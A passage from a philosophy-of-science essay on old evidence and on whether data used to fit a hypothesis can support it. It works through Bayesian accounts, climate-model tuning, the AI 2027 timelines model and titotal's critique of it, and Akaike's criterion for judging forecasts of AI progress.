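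For Mercury, this gives a large likelihood ratio. General relativity implied 43 seconds of arc, well within the stated error of the observed 45, so the probability of the observation under that theory is close to 1. Classical gravitational theory, the only serious rival at the time, left the whole 45 unexplained, nine times the stated error, so the probability under that theory is extremely small. Howson concludes that the perihelion strongly confirms general relativity as long as the theory's prior probability was not negligible. He thinks the prior was clearly not negligible, given the theory's simplicity and unity.

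He insists on the prior because a likelihood ratio is easy to inflate. Suppose someone tosses a fair-looking coin 100 times and then proposes that the coin was bound to give exactly the observed number of heads and that most of the Moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis gives the result a probability of 1, far more than the fair-coin hypothesis does, but nobody would think the tosses had confirmed it.

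The likelihood ratio for Mercury is so large that any reasonable prior gives the same verdict. The ratio for the compute series is 4, so the prior matters a great deal. A prior of 0.1 for steady growth rises to 0.31, while a prior of 0.5 rises to 0.8. Howson accepts that a smaller ratio makes the result less determinate, and thinks it should. For a scaling forecast, it is better to state the likelihood ratio and the rival hypothesis and let readers apply their own priors than to publish a single final probability.

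### Learning that a theory explains the data

None of this explains what happened to Einstein in 1915. He already knew about the perihelion, and he discovered that his theory implied it. Garber, Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto each proposed in 1983 that this discovery raised his confidence. They hold that learning R, the statement that T entails E, can raise the probability of T even when E is already certain.

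Orthodox Bayesianism cannot represent such learning. If T entails E, then R is a logical truth, and the rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal Bayesian has always known R. Garber calls the assumption that an ideal Bayesian knows every logical truth "logical omniscience" and finds it absurd. He thinks not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress.

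Garber treats Bayesian reasoning as a pocket calculator for a particular problem instead of a machine for the whole of science. It includes only the statements that matter to the problem, and it treats R as a single unit without checking whether R is a logical truth. To give R some of its meaning, Garber requires that anyone certain of both T and R also be certain of E. He proves that a person can then be uncertain about R without breaking the rules of probability. As Sprenger reports, Garber also shows that there are infinitely many probability assignments in which E is certain and learning R raises the probability of T. This establishes that such a rise is possible, but not when to expect one.

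Jeffrey tried to supply the missing conditions. The most important is that learning that T entails E or entails its negation should not make T less probable. His example was Newton, who expected his theory of gravitation to bear on the tides before he knew what it implied about them, and counted this in its favour.

John Earman showed in 1992 that the condition has strange results. Suppose we think T equally likely to entail E and to entail not-E. Since E is certain, T must be false if it entails not-E. Learning that T entails one or the other, without learning which, therefore lowers T's probability unless T is at least twice as probable given that it entails E as it was at the start. A theory that began above 0.5 could never meet this requirement, and there is no obvious reason why old evidence should be unable to support theories that are already probable. Sprenger adds that Newton's reasoning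 is a poor argument for believing a theory that makes definite predictions, though a good one for working on it.

Earman considered other conditions, with little more success. One is that T is more probable if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor its negation. Sprenger thinks this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Another requires scientists to be certain from the start that T entails either E or its negation, which Earman himself thought too strong. Even Einstein's paper on Mercury left a gap, because he had not proved that his solution was the only one.

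Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, replaced entailment with adequate explanation and added the theory's leading rival to the analysis. Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, presents their argument as having four assumptions. Two are that theory T is more probable if it alone explains evidence E than if neither theory does, and more probable than if only the rival does. The other two are that if both theories explain E, T is more probable than if only the rival does, and at least as probable as if neither does. T is then at least as probable in every case where it explains E as in any case where it does not, so learning that T explains E raises T's probability.

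### Sprenger's theorem with numbers

Sprenger combines the discovery of R with counterfactual credences. His probabilities belong to an imagined scientist who understands the theories well but reasons imperfectly and does not know the full record of observations, so E is less than certain for her. He proves that learning R raises her belief in T, given E, if three conditions hold:

1. p(E | T, R) = 1. If T is true and entails E, then E is certain.
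2. p(E | not-T, R) = p(E | not-T, not-R) > 0. If T is false, it makes no difference to E whether T entails it. Finding out that Nostradamus's discredited astrology predicted an event, for example, should not change anyone's opinion about whether the event will happen.
3. p(E | T, not-R) < [(1 − p(R | not-T)) / p(R | not-T)] × [p(R | T) / (1 − p(R | T))]. If T is true but does not entail E, then E should not be too probable.

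The limit in the third condition is at least 1 whenever R is equally probable whether T is true or false. The condition then holds for any theory that, without R, would leave some doubt about E.

Suppose T is a new theory of how neural networks learn, and E is the measured rate at which their loss falls as they grow. The scientist gives T a probability of 0.2. She gives a probability of 0.5 that T entails E if T is true, and 0.3 if T is false. If T is true but doesn't entail E, she gives E a probability of 0.2, and if T is false, she gives E a probability of 0.1. The limit in the third condition is (0.7/0.3) × (0.5/0.5), or about 2.3, so 0.2 is well below it.

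| Case | Probability of the case | Probability of E in that case | Probability of the case and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, entails E | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| T true, does not entail E | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| T false, entails E | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| T false, does not entail E | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.056 |

The last column adds up to 0.200, and the cases in which T is true contribute 0.120 of it, so the probability of T given E is 0.120/0.200, or 0.60. If the scientist then proves that T entails E, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability rises to 0.100/0.124, or about 0.81. If she proves that T does not entail E, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability falls to about 0.26, so the result of the derivation can count against T.

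The odds on T rise from 1.5 to about 4.2, a factor of about 2.8, which is the product of two factors of 5/3. One comes from her opinion that true theories are more likely than false ones to entail E, 0.5 against 0.3. The other comes from p(E | T), which was 0.6 while she was unsure what T implied and becomes 1 once she knows. If she drops her opinion about true theories and gives R a probability of 0.3 whether T is true or false, her belief in T still rises, from 0.52 to 0.71.

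Sprenger extends the theorem to theories that make E highly probable without entailing it. He also points out that if someone built a theory to fit E, R was bound to be true given E, so p(R | E) = 1 and learning R does not change the theory's probability. In the example, p(R | E) is 0.124/0.200, or 0.62, so the derivation could have failed.

### Objections to the dynamic solutions

Van Fraassen doubts that Garber's R means "T entails E". Garber requires only that someone certain of T and R be certain of E, and "T and E are both true" also meets that requirement. A natural further requirement is that a person be certain of R if, whatever she might go on to learn, she would be certain of E given T. But someone already certain of E will stay certain of it whatever she learns, so this requirement makes her certain of R from the start. R then amounts to "either T is false or E is true", which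 anyone who knows E already knows. The only way van Fraassen sees to avoid this is to consider what the person might have believed if she had not known E, and he regards that as hopeless. Sprenger openly takes this approach, so his answer to the dynamic question depends on a satisfactory answer to the static one.

Howson's main objection is that these solutions misidentify the evidence. Physicists say that Mercury's orbit confirmed general relativity. Garber's view implies that they were mistaken and that a piece of mathematics confirmed the theory. Howson grants that the derivation made Einstein more confident, but points out that a drug could also make someone more confident in a theory without being evidence for it.

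He is right that the orbit is the evidence, but the derivation still matters. In the worked example, the scientist had put the probability of E given T at 0.6, and proving R showed her that it is 1. This corrected one of the likelihoods, and someone who doesn't yet know what a theory implies can't calculate the ratio Howson relies on. Howson's account is better for judging how strongly E supports T once the implications are clear, while Sprenger's is better for judging how much a derivation should change someone's mind.

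Kinney's objection matters more for AI, because scaling theories and forecasts usually make the data probable without entailing them. For the sake of argument, he accepts Garber's solution for strict entailment, but he denies that it extends to weaker kinds of explanation. In his example, doctors estimate how probable it is that a patient with lung cancer smokes. If they already know how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease, those frequencies determine the estimate, and learning that smoking explains lung cancer should not change it. If they do not know the frequencies, learning them is new evidence, so there is no problem of old evidence to solve.

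Kinney also questions Sprenger's third condition. Economists often explain real events with models they know to be false, so a theory's truth may not affect whether it explains E. If so, the condition requires E to be more probable if T is true and explains E than if T is true but does not explain it. Kinney sees no good reason to accept this when T explains E without entailing it.

The argument about frequencies is convincing for lung cancer, where nobody has to work out what the hypothesis implies, but it is weaker where a theory's consequences are hard to derive. A scientist might expect her theory to give the observed data a probability of 0.3 and find, after months of calculation, that it gives them 0.9. She would then have learned something about the theory that no table of frequencies contained. Kinney agrees that such a surprise seems to support the theory, and he blames Bayesian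 confirmation theory for failing to represent this.

One of his examples closely resembles a scaling law. Statisticians fit a line to data and find its slope, and scientists working independently develop a theory that implies the same slope. Kinney agrees that this can support the theory, but says it does so because the theory entails that slope, so the case falls under Garber's original solution.

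### Theories that explain scaling exponents

In the power laws that relate a model's loss to its size, the exponent determines how fast the loss falls. Researchers fitted these exponents to data before they had an accepted explanation for them. Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found about 0.34 using an equation that included a floor below which the loss cannot fall. A theory that now yields one of these exponents can draw support from it, as Einstein's theory did from the already known motion of Mercury, provided that the exponent was not used in developing the theory.

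*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers such a theory. A language model represents each feature of its text, such as a word or an idea, as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions is the model's width. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another and cause errors. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves this interference. If interference causes most of the avoidable loss, that loss should be proportional to 1/m.

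Liu and his co-authors tested the idea on a small artificial network adapted from one that Anthropic had used to study superposition. They adjusted weight decay, a training setting, to control how strongly features overlapped. When superposition was weak, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did too, but when it was strong, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many patterns of frequency. They then reported that openly available language models were in the strong regime and that their loss fell roughly as 1/m. They also found the results of Hoffmann and colleagues consistent with the theory.

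Comparing the theory with the figure of 0.34 requires converting width into number of parameters. If designers make models deeper in proportion to their width, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width, and the predicted exponent is about 1/3. If they keep the depth fixed, the number grows roughly as the square, and the predicted exponent is 1/2. The match therefore depends on the shape of the models, which anyone can look up without knowing the losses.

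The theory gets 1/m from the geometry of overlapping directions, without using a measured exponent. The exponent is therefore use-novel by Worrall's test from the previous section, because one can construct the theory without it. But the measured exponents may still have shaped the work. The researchers set out to explain a power law that was already famous, and they knew roughly what a successful explanation had to produce. They could have dropped an artificial network that gave the wrong slope. A theory that gives 1/3 agrees with the 2022 figure but is far from the 2020 one, so choosing which measurement to explain also uses the data. There are good independent reasons to prefer an equation with a floor, but a judge should record the choice.

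Sprenger's framework can account for this kind of influence. By Bayes's theorem, learning R cannot raise belief in T, given E, by more than a factor of 1/p(R | E). Suppose a judge thinks that theorists who know the exponent seldom publish a theory that misses it, so before checking the derivation she puts the probability of a match at 0.95. If her belief in T starts at 0.60, a successful derivation can raise it to at most 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. If she instead thinks that the geometry left the theorists little freedom, and puts the probability of a match at only 0.62, as in the worked example, her belief can rise much further. Her estimate of that freedom matters more here than how closely the numbers agree.

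Rival explanations also limit the support. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) had already derived exponents from the number of dimensions along which the data effectively vary. Where both theories yield the observed exponent, it does little to favour one over the other, although it can support both against the view that the power law is an accident. The finding that real language models are strongly superposed does more to distinguish the theories. Superposition concerns how a model arranges its features, which the earlier loss measurements did not reveal, so the 2025 theory could have reproduced the exponent perfectly and still been wrong about superposition.

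## Judging what the data used in fitting can support

Many scientists and philosophers have held that data used to build a hypothesis give it no support. Worrall calls this the "no double use" rule. If the rule is right, most scaling forecasts have very little evidence supporting them, because the forecasters fitted their curves to nearly all the available data.

The philosopher Ronald Giere gave a well-known argument for the rule in the 1980s. He argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only by testing it, and that a test must be one that the hypothesis could fail. Once someone has adjusted a hypothesis to fit certain facts, those facts can't refute it. For example, a forecaster who picks the doubling time that best matches ten years of training runs would have found a match whatever the runs had been.

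### Two meanings of "fits no matter what"

Howson answers with the example of an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ball 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets 300 white balls. Standard statistics gives an estimate of 30% white, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. The draws are plainly good evidence for this estimate, and the only evidence anyone has, but under the rule they do not support it because the estimate came from them.

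Mayo gives a simpler example. She averages her logic students' scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and gets 1121. The scores she used to calculate this figure are also the best possible grounds for believing it.

Mayo thinks Giere's argument confuses two meanings of "fits no matter what". It can mean that the procedure will produce a fitting hypothesis whatever the data turn out to be, which is true of the class average and harmless. It can also mean that the hypothesis would have fitted the data even if it were false. That would be a serious fault, and Mayo writes, in a sentence Worrall quotes, that "what matters is not whether passing is assured but whether erroneous passing is". The class average does not have this fault, because if the true average had been 1000, the calculation would have given 1000 and nobody would have proposed 1121.

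Her distinction separates claims that forecasters often make together. Suppose a fit to ten years of training runs gives a compute doubling time of six months. If compute had doubled once a year over that period, the fit would have given about twelve months, so the runs are good evidence that the past doubling time was close to six. The forecaster may add that compute will go on doubling every six months until 2030. The fit would have been just as good if growth were about to stop, so it gives little support to this second claim.

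Worrall finds it odd to call the class average a hypothesis, since Mayo already has every score and is only summarising them. A past doubling time is also close to a summary. It becomes a forecast when someone adds that the growth is exponential and will continue. Worrall's own account addresses how far fitted data can support such claims.

### Support that depends on the core claim

Worrall returns to the sodium lamp, whose wavelength the wave theory leaves open. A physicist shines the light through two narrow slits a distance d apart onto a screen at a distance D. Bright bands appear on the screen, and X is the distance from the central band to the next one. The wave theory implies that the wavelength λ is

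λ = d × X / √(X² + D²)

If the slits are 0.2 millimetres apart, the screen is one metre away and X is 2.945 millimetres, the wavelength is about 589 billionths of a metre. Anyone who accepts the wave theory must accept this value, within a small measurement error. But the measurement gives someone who doubts the theory no reason to accept it, because a different X would simply have led to a different wavelength.

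Worrall compares this with a creationist defence that he credits to Gosse. Someone who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC, much as it is now, can look at the fossils and conclude that God put those patterns in the rocks. Given that belief, the fossils are excellent evidence for this more specific version of it, but they are no evidence for the belief itself. The physicist reasons in the same way, and the wave theory is in a better position only because other experiments had already supported it.

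Fitted data therefore give conditional support. Given the data, someone who accepts the core claim should accept the specific version with about the same confidence, but the data don't show how much confidence the core claim deserves. Worrall applies this to the urn as well. The draws support the figure of 30% on the assumption that the proportion stays fixed, but they were not meant to test that assumption. If someone had been swapping balls during the experiment, the same calculation would still have produced an estimate.

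He describes two ways for evidence to support the core claim itself. One is for the fitted version to predict something other than the data used to fit it. Once the two-slit experiment has fixed the wavelength, the theory predicts the pattern that the same light will make through a single slit. In the 1840s Adams and Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet would have to be if Newton's theory was correct. The irregularities were evidence for the planet only to someone who already accepted Newton's theory, but the discovery of Neptune supported the theory as well.

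The other way is for the evidence to follow from the core claim with hardly any adjustment. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars but sometimes stops and moves backward for a while. Ptolemy's system, in which the Earth is at rest, reproduced this by putting Mars on a small extra circle, and astronomers chose the circle's size and speed to fit the observations. In Copernicus's system, the Earth moves faster than Mars on a smaller orbit, and Mars appears to move backward whenever the Earth overtakes it. Both systems needed fitting to get the exact positions right, but Copernicus's system produced the backward motion without any.

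A forecast of training compute can gain support in the same ways. If a doubling time fitted to training runs also gives the right number of chips sold, the chip sales support the claim of exponential growth. A theory that companies reinvest a fixed share of rising revenue would imply exponential growth without using data from the runs. Forecasters would still have to estimate the growth rate from the runs, and the runs' support for that rate would be conditional.

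### The penalty for open parameters

Worrall's account distinguishes two kinds of support but does not measure either. Bayesians can put numbers on both, because they treat a core claim with an open parameter as a collection of specific hypotheses, one for each value. The probability of the data under the core claim is then an average over those values, weighted by how plausible each was before the data came in:

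P(E | B) = P(E | B₁) × P(B₁ | B) + P(E | B₂) × P(B₂ | B) + …

Suppose core claim A allows only one growth rate, perhaps because it comes from a theory of chip production and budgets. Core claim B allows ten rates, including A's, and treats them as equally likely. The data have a probability of 0.5 under A's rate and almost 0 under the other nine. Their probability under B is therefore only about 0.05, because nine tenths of B's probability was on rates that turned out to be wrong. The data favor A over B by about 10 to 1, although the fitted version of B matches them exactly as well as A does.

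For anyone who accepts B, the same data raise the probability of the fitting rate from 0.1 to nearly 1. But they also make B less probable compared with A. If the judge began with even odds, B falls from 0.5 to 1/11, or about 0.09. A was riskier than B, since data that fitted any of the other nine rates would have all but refuted it.

A forecaster who starts from B cannot avoid the penalty by presenting the fitted rate as if it were the only one B allowed. The hypothesis with that rate gives the data a probability of 0.5, as A does. But it was one of ten equally likely versions of B, so its prior probability is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for A, and the odds are still 10 to 1 in favor of A.

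The ten rates need not be equally likely, and Howson used this point in 1988 to argue that Bayesians need no special rule about data used in fitting. Suppose independent facts about company revenue had made the fitting rate the most plausible of the ten, with a probability of 0.4 given B. The data then have a probability of 0.2 under B, and A's advantage shrinks from 10 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. Under a third claim, C, the fitting rate was always implausible, with a probability of 0.02. The data have a probability of 0.01 under C, so they favor B over C by 20 to 1, even though B and C each have one open parameter and fit equally well once it is set. C looks suspicious because it needs an implausible value to fit, not because it was fitted, since B was fitted too.

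The weights must come from something other than the data under assessment, because otherwise the judge counts those data twice. The weights are often hard to defend, so the penalty is usually a rough estimate. But the penalty disappears only when the core claim already pointed to the value that the data later picked out.

### Tuning climate models

Climate scientists face the same problem, and philosophers have debated their case in detail. A climate model contains quantities that nobody can measure well, so scientists tune them until the model reproduces past observations. One is the effect of aerosols, small particles from industry and other sources that reflect sunlight, alter clouds and, on the whole, cool the Earth. In a chapter of the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, Randall and Wood advised that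 agreement with an observation used in tuning cannot build confidence in the model.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reply that a Bayesian has no reason to accept this as a general rule. They distinguish two practices that people call double-counting. In double-counting I, scientists use data to favor some settings of a model over others. This is what tuning is, so it can hardly be improper. In double-counting II, they use the same data to favor one whole model over another. Worrall's account seems to forbid this, but the averages in the previous section allow it.

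Steele and Werndl give the example of a straight line and a quadratic curve. Each has two open parameters with four possible values, so each comes in 16 versions. If the 16 lines fit the data better on average than the 16 curves, and all versions were equally plausible beforehand, the data support the line over the curve. The same data also show which line is best. Both shapes have the same number of open parameters, so the result does not come from a penalty for complexity.

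Steele and Werndl's real example is a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who compared simulations of the past two and a half centuries of warming. Some simulations included only human influences, while others added natural ones, such as changes in the Sun. Harvey and Kaufmann tried aerosol effects from 0 to −3 on the usual scale and a range of values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. All the best-fitting simulations included natural influences and had aerosol effects between 0 and −1.5. Harvey and Kaufmann had thus used the same temperature record to narrow the range of aerosol effects and to favor models with natural influences, and Steele and Werndl see nothing wrong with that.

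Worrall answers such cases by saying that some of the data fix the parameters and the rest test the core claim, so nobody uses any data twice. For instance, two points are enough to fix a straight line, and the other eight in a series of ten could have fallen far from it. Steele and Werndl object that when measurements contain errors, every point carries some information about the parameters, and setting most points aside wastes it. They are right, but Worrall's description helps explain why ten points close to a line are better evidence for the line than two points exactly on it.

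Steele and Werndl do not conclude that climate forecasts are well supported. They point out that past data can favor one forecast over another only if the past bears on the future, and some climate scientists doubt that it does once the climate enters a state nobody has observed. Judging a model against every alternative also brings back the difficulty of saying how probable the data would be if the model were false. Keeping one set of past data for tuning and another for testing solves neither problem.

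Mathias Frisch took the other side. In *Predictivism and old evidence* (2015), he defends a weak form of predictivism, which holds only in some cases, including climate modelling. In *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014), he explained that a successful prediction can be evidence that a model has good features that are hard to detect in any other way. A climate model has so many interacting parts that no one can tell by inspection whether it represents clouds well enough.

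Suppose a team is unsure whether its model has sound physics. Tuning can make almost any model match the last century's temperatures, so the probability of a match is 0.95 if the physics is sound and 0.90 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. The team then compares the model with ten years of temperatures that were not used in the tuning. The probability of a match is 0.8 if the physics is sound and 0.2 if it is not, a ratio of 4. This calculation is consistent with Bayes's theorem, and Frisch himself offers a Bayesian version of his thesis. He disagrees with Steele and Werndl less than it first appears, because they show that no general rule forbids using data twice, while he gives a reason why data used in tuning will often be weak evidence.

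In a later paper, Steele and Werndl acknowledged that scientists have good reason to be suspicious when they choose a model's settings to cancel out other errors in it. They reported that the IPCC took much the same view in its next assessment, holding that a fit to the tuning data gives a model little or no confirmation.

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, also found a special case in which Worrall's rule holds exactly. Take two equations with no allowance for error:

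z = ax + by + c

z = dx + ey² + f

Each equation has three free parameters, so three observations are enough to fix them. Steele and Werndl use z = 6 at x = 1 and y = 2, z = 8 at x = 2 and y = 3, and z = 12 at x = 2 and y = 4. Both equations fit all three perfectly. If every version of both equations was initially equally probable, these observations do not favor either one. At x = 3 and y = 4, the first fitted equation gives 10 and the second gives about 11.1. A fourth observation of 10, which was not used in fitting, therefore refutes the second equation but not the first.

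Real measurements contain errors, so this case is rare. Steele and Werndl conclude that support for the intuition that unused data are special depends on the theory of confirmation. Bayesian methods and ordinary significance tests do not support it in general. Methods designed to prevent overfitting, such as Akaike's criterion, support it in part. *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (Werndl 2015) finds the same for cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to some of the data and tests it on the rest.

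### What fixed the AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a team that included the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent in 2027. The modelling behind that date comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as a leading company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for every research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

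The simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizons, using the horizon for an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. Its main inputs came from several sources.

| Input | Value | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Initial doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgment, weighing several measured trends |
| Shape of the trend | Faster than exponential: 45% (Lifland), 40% (Jurkovic) | Judgment, citing a recent speed-up and conceptual arguments |
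| Shortening of each doubling | 10% | Judgment |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judgment |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgment, informed by past price falls |

METR's data fully determined only the starting horizon, but also guided the choice of doubling time. METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the second estimate came from few data points. A separate coding benchmark gave 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months.

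Both forecasters gave most of the remaining probability to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In the faster-than-exponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore passes every horizon within 45 months of its start. An exponential curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months would double ten times in that period and reach 256 hours.

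The table below shows how much this choice matters. It assumes a 2,000-hour working year, as Lifland and Jurkovic do, and omits the model's other adjustments, such as the one for AI systems' help with AI research.

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (250 hours) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (20,000 hours) | 73 months | 37 months |

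The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80. With a constant doubling time, the trend would reach them 28 months apart. On the accelerating curve, the gap is only about 8 months, because the later doublings happen so quickly.

### titotal's criticism

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model and its code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) shows that the date at which the accelerating curve becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon, the one input taken directly from a measurement. It depends only on the initial doubling time divided by the rate of shortening, or 4.5 / 0.1. When another user started the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved out to 2035.

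The 10% was among the most influential numbers in the model, yet Lifland and Jurkovic had not explained the choice or given it a range of uncertainty. titotal then fitted all three parameters of the accelerating curve to METR's 11 data points and got a shortening of 8.4% per doubling. This gives a figure near 10% only conditional support, in Worrall's sense, because it assumes that the curve has this shape. Another accelerating curve that titotal fitted, also with three parameters, matched the points about equally well. Extended to 2030, the first curve gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

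The METR data thus give very little reason to prefer one of these two shapes over the other. Unless the best-fitting values for one shape were much more plausible in advance than those for the other, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the judge's preference depends on their prior opinion. titotal also drew six curves that one could defend by giving reasons to discount some of the data. The curves put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. titotal endorsed none of the six and did not treat them as equally likely.

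The recent speed-up was also used twice in the model. It helped lower the doubling time from 7 months to 4.5, and Lifland and Jurkovic cited it again as a reason to expect acceleration. Both uses would be acceptable under Steele and Werndl's analysis if a single calculation fitted each shape to the whole series. But each shape would then have its own doubling time, and the exponential's might be closer to 7 months. At a constant 7 months per doubling, reaching Jurkovic's requirement takes 70 months instead of 45. Using 4.5 months for both shapes therefore built part of the acceleration into the exponential forecast, which was meant to exclude it.

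The forecasters preferred a more complicated method, which began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks for AI systems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and projected that AI systems would match the best human experts in 2026. The scores could not determine where the curve would level off, so the forecasters assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, well above the 1.5 they took as expert level. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the best scores were already close to it. titotal also found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand, and Lifland said the curve had informed his. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word because one of its tables listed the ranges. A reader who saw the graph could still easily have thought the RE-Bench scores determined the forecast.

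titotal's most productive test was to run the model backward. It implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Nobody had fitted the model to the earlier period, so old information was able to expose a fault in it.

### The reply and the later model

The forecasters paid titotal $500 and replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They traced the backward result largely to a programming error in how the model raised the speed of research between the present and when superhuman coders arrive. In an example that Lifland and Jurkovic later added to their write-up, research starts at 1.1 times its normal speed and ends at 8.5 times. Halfway through, the speed should be 1.87 times normal, but the code gave 3.06.

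Correcting this error moved Lifland's median date by about nine months. All the corrections and improvements, including some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon model. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The changes were mostly to the code and the assumptions, so METR's measurements were compatible with either date.

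The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and admitted that they had not checked the model against the past before publishing it. With the error fixed, the accelerating curve matched past horizons much better and the exponential one worse, which they attributed to luck. They argued that rough models are better than intuition alone, and that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive. This is a fair defence of publishing the model, but it adds no evidence for the curve.

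They stood by the acceleration and thought they should have given it more than 45%. They argued that an AI system much more capable than people would outperform them on tasks of every length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, and that a system that acquires these skills for one long task can use them on longer ones.

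If these arguments succeed, they give the core claim the independent support that Worrall asks for. However, they support only the claim that growth will accelerate at some point. Growth could stay exponential for years before speeding up, and neither argument yields a figure of 10%. The premise about infinite horizons is also open to dispute. A reader of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected that a superhuman system needs a horizon longer than a human career, which is still finite.

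In a May 2025 update, Lifland had already given the rate of shortening an uncertainty range and allowed the acceleration to begin later. By titotal's reading of the code, the curve accelerated from the start in about 25% of simulations, never accelerated in about 10%, and began as an exponential before accelerating in the rest. This fits the conceptual arguments better, but it adds another free parameter, the horizon at which acceleration begins, and titotal saw nothing in METR's data to determine its value. On 31 December 2025 the forecasters replaced the model and added a disclaimer to the old one that it relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

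Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* claims that the acceleration has already begun for software tasks whose results are easy to check, where a system can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes. Its reason is again that such a system's horizon has no upper limit. This is the same conceptual argument applied to a narrower field, where measurements could more easily prove it wrong.

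## Testing a forecast on data it was not fitted to

A curve can match every past measurement and still forecast badly. *Hunting and Snooping* (Mayo, 1996) begins with the philosopher Charles Peirce's remark that "a curve may be drawn through any given series of points". Anyone judging the forecast therefore also needs to see how well the curve predicts data that was not used to produce it.

### Overfitting and Akaike's criterion

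Every measurement contains noise. An estimate of a model's training compute may be wrong by a factor of two because the developer never published the number of chips, and a test score may be a few points too high by luck. Overfitting means adjusting a curve until it follows both the trend and the noise. Later measurements will contain different noise, so these adjustments make the forecast worse.

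In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate, from the fitted data alone, how well an equation will predict new data. The forecaster finds the parameter values that fit best, takes the logarithm of the probability that this version gives the data, and subtracts the number of parameters, k:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version) − k

A higher score means better expected predictions. The reason for penalising each parameter by one unit is easiest to see when the equation has the right shape and the noise is bell-shaped with a known spread. The best-fitting curve partly follows the noise in the data used to fit it, so it fits those data better than the true curve does, by an average of half a unit per parameter. It fits new data, which have new noise, worse than the true curve does by the same average amount. Its fit to the old data therefore overstates how well it will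 predict new data by an average of one unit per parameter.

Suppose a forecaster has ten yearly figures for the logarithm of training compute and tries two curves.

| Curve | Parameters | Log-probability of the data | Akaike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | −12.0 | −14.0 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 6 | −9.5 | −15.5 |

The polynomial fits better, but the straight line has the higher score. With so few points, the correction should be larger. Werndl gives a small-sample version, which amounts to subtracting a further k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of data points. This lowers the line's score by another 0.9, to −14.9, and the polynomial's by another 14, to −29.5. AI forecasts often rest on about as few points, as titotal's fits to METR's horizons did.

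Akaike's method uses every datum twice, once to fit the curve and once to score it. Werndl interprets the penalty it subtracts as a correction for this double use. If the forecaster had instead scored the fitted curve on ten fresh measurements, the estimate would have needed no correction. Akaike's penalty depends only on the number of parameters, unlike the Bayesian penalty in the previous section.

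An Akaike score estimates how well a curve would predict new data from the same source, which for a yearly series means something like a second set of measurements for the same years. It does not estimate how well the curve will predict values four years later, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know. Where an exponential and a logistic curve fit the past equally well, the logistic scores one unit lower because it has an extra parameter, but that difference is not evidence that growth will never level off. *Model Selection* argues more generally that no universal principle favors simple hypotheses, and that when simplicity seems to count, it is a proxy for background facts. For training compute, those would be facts about chip factories, electricity and budgets.

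### When it matters who predicted

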